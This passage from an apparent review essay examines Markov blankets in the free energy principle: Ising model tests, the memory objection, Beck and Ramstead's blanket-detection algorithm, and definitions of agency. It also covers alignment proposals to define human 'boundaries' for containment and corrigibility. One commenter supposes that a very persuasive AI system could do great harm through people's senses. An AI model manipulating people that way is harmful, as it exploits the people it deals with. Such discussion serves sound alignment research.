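The second test used an Ising model, a network of units that each take the value +1 or −1 and update one at a time in response to their neighbours. The network had only six units, so Aguilera and colleagues could calculate its steady state exactly, without sampling error. They compared an equilibrium version, in which all couplings were equal, with versions whose couplings varied at random and so could be stronger in one direction than in the other. They examined 10,000 configurations.

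| Average coupling (J₀) | Spread of couplings (ΔJ) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | At equilibrium; exact blanket |
| 1 | 0.3 | Out of equilibrium; blanket fails, most clearly near the transition between order and disorder |
| 0 | 0.3 | Out of equilibrium; blanket fails |

The further a network was from equilibrium, the more the outside revealed about the inside. This is awkward for a theory mainly about living things, though networks of six variables may be a poor guide to a cell. Aguilera and Buckley (2022) say in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* that blankets far from equilibrium require very particular conditions, and that it would be a significant discovery about biology if organisms met them.

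### Memory

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, argue that organisms had better not meet them. If b is a blanket at the steady state, a standard result in information theory called the data processing inequality implies

I(i ; e) ≤ I(b ; e)

where I is the amount of information that two variables share. In words, the internal states can know no more about the outside world than the blanket shows at that moment.

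If you memorise a random ten-digit phone number from a piece of paper and then put the paper in a box, the number is both in your head and in the box, but your senses no longer register it. Your internal states and the outside world therefore share about 33 bits of information that the blanket lacks, so they are not independent given the blanket.

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that systems with Friston blankets have no memory. This is slightly too strong, because an internal state could still hold a record of something that has since vanished from the world. But such a record would be useless for knowing the current state of the world outside the system, which is much of what memory is for.

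Parr and colleagues had replied to a similar worry in *Memory and Markov blankets* (2021), observing that inside and outside can share additional information while a system is still approaching a steady state. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that the most interesting uses of the free energy principle would then not involve Friston blankets. They add that many active-inference models use past observations, and none of them depends on a Friston blanket.

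### Blankets over whole histories

Virgo and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to draw a separate copy of each variable for every moment. Influences then run only forwards in time, so the loops disappear and Pearl's theorem applies again. The theorem implies that, once the effects of the starting conditions have faded, the present internal and external states are independent given the whole *history* of the sensory and active states. Your knowledge of the world can then depend on everything you have ever sensed.

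The one-way barrier passes this test. Its internal state depends only on the barrier's past and on its own random jolts, so anyone who knows that past learns nothing more about the internal state from e.

Friston and several collaborators have likewise moved from blankets over states to blankets over paths. Possati (2025) notes in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* that this version does not need a steady state. Beck and Ramstead (2025) concede in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that systems with sparse coupling do not generally have blankets at the steady state. But they argue that a blanket over paths always exists if inside and outside do not interact directly, because once the barrier's path is known, it acts as an outside force on two separate systems.

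That is nearly right, but inside and outside must also not both drive the same barrier variable. If they do, knowing that variable's path makes them relevant to each other, just as a power surge becomes relevant to movement once we know the alarm has gone off. The two-way barrier above, for example, is an exact blanket at any single moment, but the covariance of e and i given the barrier's whole history up to the present is about −0.025. Friston's separation of sensory from active states avoids this problem because external states do not drive active ones and internal states do not drive sensory ones.

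Defining blankets over paths answers the objection about memory, but such blankets are far too common to identify anything. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. Earlier work reduced the number by requiring the parts of an object and its blanket to stay the same over time. They consider this rule too strict because it excludes a flame travelling along a fuse, and too lax because any connected stretch of the fuse qualifies as an object.

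### Approximate blankets in large systems

Another repair accepts that blankets are inexact. In *The Markov blanket trick* (2021), Raja and colleagues argued that the free energy principle does not describe some interesting systems, because it requires blankets and those systems lack them. In *One person's modus ponens* (2022), Ramstead accepts that the argument is valid but cites a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel to reject the premise that some interesting systems lack blankets.

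*Weak Markov blankets in high-dimensional, sparsely-coupled random dynamical systems* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) defines a "blanket index" that measures how far a system is from having an exact Markov blanket. The index is zero for an exact blanket and tends to zero as the number of variables grows. Ramstead concludes that essentially all sufficiently large systems have blankets "in the appropriate sense", although the paper's title restricts the result to sparsely coupled systems.

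The result weakens the case from six-variable examples, since a cell has vastly more variables, but whether it helps with organisms is less clear. A remembered phone number is a tiny part of what goes on in a body, so an index for the whole system could be close to zero even if the exceptions include most of what the organism knows. And if nearly every large system has an approximate blanket, having one does not distinguish an organism from a bucket of water.

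Possati also treats independence as a matter of degree, assigning each point in space a "blanket density" between 0 and 1, where 1 means complete isolation. Possati argues that inference is possible only where the density is below 1. On this view, the free energy principle is a regularity that holds in some places rather than a general law.

### An algorithm for blankets that move

Beck and Ramstead use simplicity to choose among the surplus of blankets. Their algorithm takes measurements of many small elements over time and labels each element, at each moment, as internal, boundary or environment. Labels can change, so an object can move or replace its matter, but an element must join the boundary before it can pass from inside to outside. The algorithm also fits a small set of variables that summarise how each group behaves. It alternates between revising the labels and revising these variables,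 and favours the division that gives the simplest account of the whole system. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each data set and kept the run with the lowest variational free energy.

They tested it on four simulations:

- **Newton's cradle.** Five balls hang in a row, and swinging one into the rest sends another out at the far end. An older method with fixed blankets always chose the middle ball as the object. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared only briefly during collisions. Its next most common answer made the still balls the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other.
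- **A burning fuse.** After training on 200 simulated flames, the algorithm usually labelled the burning zone as the object, with a boundary in front and behind. Some runs chose the burnt part instead, but these scored worse. The variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment and not to the flame.
- **A single Lorenz system.** Here there is just one moving point, which circles in one region and then switches to another. The algorithm called the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" in between.
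- **An artificial cell.** Particles that attract and repel one another formed a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects and the algorithm found five, including separate objects for the membrane before and after it changed shape.

The fuse result is an advance, because Friston had said in 2013 that a candle flame has no blanket, and critics had used flames as a standard counterexample. The other results show how loose the method's definition of an "object" is. In the Lorenz system, the labels distinguish two phases of one thing's motion, and in the cradle, two quite different divisions are both acceptable. Beck and Ramstead defend the labels only as aids to prediction, as Beck had in 2022. They say that choosing among blankets requires going beyond the logic of the free energy principle.

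The present version simplifies by assuming that the summary variables follow linear dynamics and that the way labels change does not depend on what the object is doing. Beck and Ramstead warn that, as a result, it can divide up data it has seen but cannot reliably predict what happens next.

The algorithm also does not test whether a system has a blanket. Beck and Ramstead build one into the model by setting to zero the terms that would let inside and outside influence each other directly. The algorithm can leave some labels unused, but testing whether the data support a blanket at all would require comparing this model with others in which those terms can vary.

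## What the dispute means for defining agents and their boundaries

Even if every organism had a Markov blanket, having one could still be a poor definition of agency, because many other things have them too. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggested in 2018 that anything with a blanket is some kind of agent, since it will appear to minimise free energy. Taken at face value, this means that part of a steam engine is an agent.

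### Governors, rocks and people

A Watt governor has two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end, on a spindle that a steam engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. Bruineberg and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg show that one can describe this arrangement as active inference and ask what anyone gains by doing so.

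A simplified version shows how little the description requires. Suppose the target is 100 revolutions a minute, and treat the engine's speed v as drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. The surprise at any speed is then (v − 100)² / 50, plus a constant. The first term is 2 at 110 revolutions and 0.5 at 105, so a valve that closes when the engine runs fast reduces surprise. Any device that holds a quantity near a set value fits the description, and the bell curve need not exist anywhere in the device.

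Other researchers have applied Friston blankets to the Earth's climate and to enzyme reactions. Beck cites the complete class theorem of decision theory as a general reason to expect such results. Roughly, if no other rule beats a decision rule across the board, then a Bayesian with some set of beliefs and goals would follow it. Beck takes this to mean that we can describe any coupled systems as an agent and its environment. If so, we learn very little about a system by finding that it fits this description.

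Hohwy has suggested looking for the systems that minimise the *most* free energy, but the amount depends on the model. If we double the standard deviation in the example to 10, slowing the engine from 110 to 105 removes only a quarter as much surprise, although the engine has done the same thing.

A defender can instead accept the governor as an agent and sort agents into kinds, as Kirchhoff and colleagues did with "mere" and "adaptive" active inference. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues offer a finer classification in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023). They call anything with a blanket a "particle", and distinguish inert particles from active ones and ordinary particles from "strange" ones. In a strange particle, active states influence internal states only through their effects on sensory states, so the particle looks as if it infers its own actions. They suggest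 strange particles may be suitable models of sentient behaviour.

This is an improvement, because it makes agency depend on how a system is organised and not just on whether it has a Markov blanket. But it still requires first dividing the world into internal, external, sensory and active states, a step the critics dispute. The condition also seems easy to meet. For example, a thermostat has the right wiring if its control circuit receives signals only from the thermometer and not from the heater.

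Rocks are a problem at the other extreme. In *Understanding agency through Markov blankets*, a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers, observes that a rock has a clear boundary that usually outlasts an animal's. The participant considers requiring an agent to exchange a moderate amount of information with its surroundings, more than a rock does but less than pure noise would, but thinks this definition misses how agents form parts of larger agents, such as families and companies. The definition would also count the governor as an agent, since it constantly exchanges information with the engine.

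A commenter on the post disputes that the rock's boundary is robust, because a hammer blow destroys a rock, while an injured person goes on existing by acting to stay within certain states. This separates people from rocks better, but the test is now whether something *maintains* its boundary. Nave similarly distinguishes organisms from machines on the grounds that organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, and concludes that stable Markov blankets are not a feature of organisms. *Markov blankets and the preformationist assumption* (Dengsø, Robertson and Constant, 2022) likewise starts from processes such as metabolism and treats the separation between organism and environment as their product. Both views define an organism by the process of repair, and a blanket is at most one way to describe the result.

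A realist about agents might also deny that a theory of agency should provide a single boundary, since a cell, a person and a company may all be agents even though one contains another. Friston's concession that no blanket is privileged would then be harmless. However, the theory would still have to exclude boundaries that belong to no agent, and allowing many boundaries makes a rule for choosing among them more important. Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of cutting a cell into five arbitrary parts, each of which can have a blanket, depending on the threshold for what counts as a connection.

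### Blankets in an agent's model of itself

Btesh and colleagues, who gave the example of the rat and the light, suggest that the blankets relevant to cognition are in an agent's own model of itself and the world. An agent needs such a model to tell the effects of its actions from everything else that happens.

In *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket* (2022), Yon and Corlett make the related proposal that minds, human or animal, may keep track of where the self stops and its surroundings begin by means of something like a Markov blanket. This makes the blanket a psychological hypothesis that experiments could test. The proposal also excludes the governor, unless someone can show that the governor represents itself.

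However, an agent's model of itself can be wrong. People who have lost an arm often still feel it, so their self-model may include a limb that no longer exists. A blanket of this kind could explain how someone reasons and acts without showing where the person's body or mind ends, a limit that Btesh and colleagues accept.

### Active inference without Friston blankets

None of this prevents engineers from using active inference to build agents. Bruineberg and colleagues set out a standard version that needs no Friston blanket:

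1. The agent has a model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations and how its actions change those states.
2. After each observation, it revises its beliefs to reduce variational free energy.
3. It lists possible policies, which are sequences of future actions, and computes the expected free energy G of each.
4. It gives each policy a probability proportional to exp(−G), so policies with lower expected free energy are more probable.
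5. It adds up the probabilities of all policies that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the highest total.

For example, suppose a robot considers moving right twice (G = 1.0), left twice (G = 1.3), or left and then right (G = 1.4). The policies have probabilities of about 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. The best single policy starts with a move to the right, but the robot goes left because the two policies that start with a move to the left have a combined probability of 0.59.

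The only blankets involved are Pearl blankets, which can speed up the second step. The robot's designer has already set the boundary by deciding which signals count as observations and which as actions, so a robot that works well is no evidence that the mathematics can be used to find an animal's boundary.

### Why alignment researchers want a boundary

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human interests, also have reason to want a formal boundary, because an instruction not to harm people or interfere in their lives is hard to make precise. If we could define a person's boundary mathematically, we might also be able to define intrusion across it, and train or constrain an AI system not to intrude.

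Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, lists eight problems that a better notion of boundaries might help with. They include containment (keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through approved channels) and corrigibility (designing a system that cooperates when its creators correct it). Critch also thinks boundaries could help different parties reach agreements, because people's preferences vary and are hard to verify, while mutual information and causation mean much the same thing to everyone. Critch speculates that, for this reason, norms of respecting boundaries tend to emerge among living systems.

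Chris Lakin has developed the idea in several posts. In an earlier version of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin hypothesised that most or all active harm from AI can be described as a forceful violation of the causal separation between humans and their environment. Murder, for example, would violate a physical boundary and mind control an informational one. In *Agent membranes and causal distance* (2024), Lakin compares this separation to a bacterium's membrane, which lets in food and keeps out toxins, and to a computer system that gives each process access only to what it needs.

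### Critch's approximate blanket

Critch describes the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the future depends on the past only through the present. Each state of the world divides into four parts, with nothing left over:

- the "viscera", V, which are the inside of the living system;
- the active boundary, A, which the viscera mainly control;
- the passive boundary, P, which the environment mainly controls;
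- the environment, E.

These correspond closely to Friston's internal, active, sensory and external states. However, Critch finds Friston's writing "somewhat inscrutable" and builds the definition from Pearl's causal networks. Critch also rejects the assumption that organisms minimise free energy. Critch argues that many settle for what is good enough, and that organisms are more likely to exist because they tend to keep themselves going as decision-makers.

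Ideally, the environment affects the viscera and the active boundary only through the passive boundary. Critch calls any departure from this "infiltration". At each step it is the conditional mutual information

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

where a prime marks the state at the next moment. This is how much the environment tells us about what the system will do next, once we know the system's whole present state. "Exfiltration" is the reverse, information that passes from the viscera to the outside without going through the active boundary. Critch then combines the values for different moments, for instance by taking their average or their maximum.

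Suppose the environment contains a random bit, and on one step in ten a leak copies it directly into the viscera. On the other steps, the corresponding internal bit is random. The two bits then match 55 per cent of the time, and infiltration is about 0.007 bits per step. If the leak copied the bit on every step, infiltration would be one bit per step.

Critch adds that the system must make decisions that keep it going. A decision rule takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a rule's predictions and the system's actual behavior measures how badly the rule describes the system. If one rule describes the system well over a long period, infiltration must have stayed low, and the system cannot have destroyed itself through its own choices.

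Lakin defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human Markov blanket. Lakin grants that real boundaries leak, since viruses get in and brain waves get out, but says people try to reduce the leakage.

This definition is too broad because it covers surgery, which gets past the skin but need not violate anything if the patient has agreed to it. Critch makes a similar point with two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Neither violates the other's boundary, because each opens its membrane according to its own decision rule. The definition is also too narrow because it leaves out lies and propaganda, which enter through the eyes and ears and so involve no infiltration. A commenter on Lakin's post objects that it doesn't help much to know you can be hijacked only through your senses. A very persuasive AI system could do a great deal of harm without any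 infiltration.

The measure also counts bits regardless of the damage they do. A single bit that decides whether a poison enters someone's blood matters more than thousands of bits of harmless radio noise, but it would barely change an average taken over a lifetime. If the poison killed the person, the death would show up only afterwards, when the decision rule no longer described the body.

### Demski's grasshopper

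In November 2023 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published a more basic objection, *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Demski praises the critique by Bruineberg and colleagues but directs the objection at other theories that use blankets to represent agents. Demski later named Critch as the main target.

Lakin gives an example in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* using a Bayesian network with a node for each small region of space at each moment. A grasshopper may jump left or right, depending on what it senses. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes, so we must choose it without knowing where the grasshopper will go. If we draw it around both possible paths, it also encloses empty air. If we enclose only the regions certain to contain the grasshopper, the blanket no longer encloses it after it jumps.

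Waiting to see which way the grasshopper jumps doesn't help us find its Markov blanket, because a blanket is defined by the variables' probabilities before we learn their values. Once we know all the values, every variable is trivially independent of the others, so any set of nodes would count as a blanket. We could instead give the grasshopper its own node that follows it wherever it goes, but then we must already know what the grasshopper is. This is close to Facchin's complaint that one must identify an organism before finding its blanket.

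John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and outside independent once we know it, not just a set of nodes in a given network. "The temperature at the grasshopper's surface" is such a variable, even though the surface moves. Demski accepted the reply and marked the post "no longer endorsed". According to a later note, the argument rested on the mistaken assumption that blankets must relate neatly to a causal model.

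Demski was right to withdraw the claim that blankets cannot follow a moving agent. But Wentworth added that the simplest version of the approach still leaves out something about "where the agent is". Suppose hungry grasshoppers jump left, towards food, and well-fed ones jump right. Someone who knows only the temperature and pressure at the grasshopper's surface can still learn whether it is hungry by seeing whether the space on the left is empty. To work, the blanket must also include the grasshopper's location.

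In the same exchange, Demski raised a worry that still applies after the retraction. Critch wants to distinguish what enters a system from what leaves it, which is a causal distinction. If we can define the blanket's variables however we like, they may no longer correspond to causes and effects in the underlying network. Another commenter suggested building a simplified causal model on top of the detailed one, so that any change to a variable in the simplified model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. This might work, but someone would have to show that such a model exists for the agents we care about.

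Beck and Ramstead's algorithm for moving blankets does not yet solve the problem. It makes the simplifying assumption that the labels change independently of what the object is doing, which is false when the grasshopper jumps.

### How much of the original objection applies to Critch

The critics' first premise is that researchers applied a statistical concept to physical systems without giving a reason. This mostly does not apply to Critch, who includes an approximate Markov blanket in the definition of a living system and offers a way to measure how far something departs from it. Stipulating a definition is not in itself a fallacy, but which things satisfy it remains an empirical question.

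The doctor's hammer is also less of a problem for Critch. He does not build the boundary from parents, children and co-parents, so the hammer never becomes part of the patient. It counts as infiltration if it acts directly on the spinal neurons, and as ordinary sensation if it acts first on a receptor in the tendon.

Even the mathematical objections to Friston's blankets largely fail against Critch's condition, which requires only that the environment doesn't help to predict the system's *next* state once the system's whole present state is known. The one-way barrier that failed to be a blanket at the steady state meets this condition if the time steps are short, because the next small change in the internal state depends only on the internal state, the barrier and random noise. Memory doesn't violate the condition either, because a memorised phone number is part of V, so the copy in the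 box adds nothing to a prediction of what you will do next. Demski suggests that Critch perhaps should not have called this a Markov blanket, and the weaker condition is easier to defend.

The third premise, that boundaries depend on the model, does apply. Critch's variables describe every detail of the world, so nobody could compute infiltration for a real person. An AI system would have to use a simplified model, and the infiltration it computed would depend on which model it chose. If the model left out the retina, light would appear to act directly on the brain, and ordinary sight would count as an intrusion.

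Many divisions of the world would also have low infiltration. A rock's behavior very reliably fits the rule "stay as you are", and a governor's actions help keep its engine from shaking itself apart. Critch avoids the word "agent" and says that living systems are often not very agentic, so the definition need not separate agents from everything else. But an AI system that protected every boundary of this kind could hardly do anything. Somebody has to tell it whose boundaries matter, and that moral judgment can't be derived from mutual information.

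Lakin suggests that an AI system might find the relevant blankets through causal discovery, or working out from data what causes what, and cites *Discovering Agents* (2022). Kenton and colleagues there define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone reversed the governor's linkage so that high speed opened the valve. The governor would keep responding as before and drive the engine faster and faster, while a human operator would soon learn to turn the valve the other way. This test distinguishes the governor from the operator without using a blanket, though whoever runs it must still choose which variables to observe and change.
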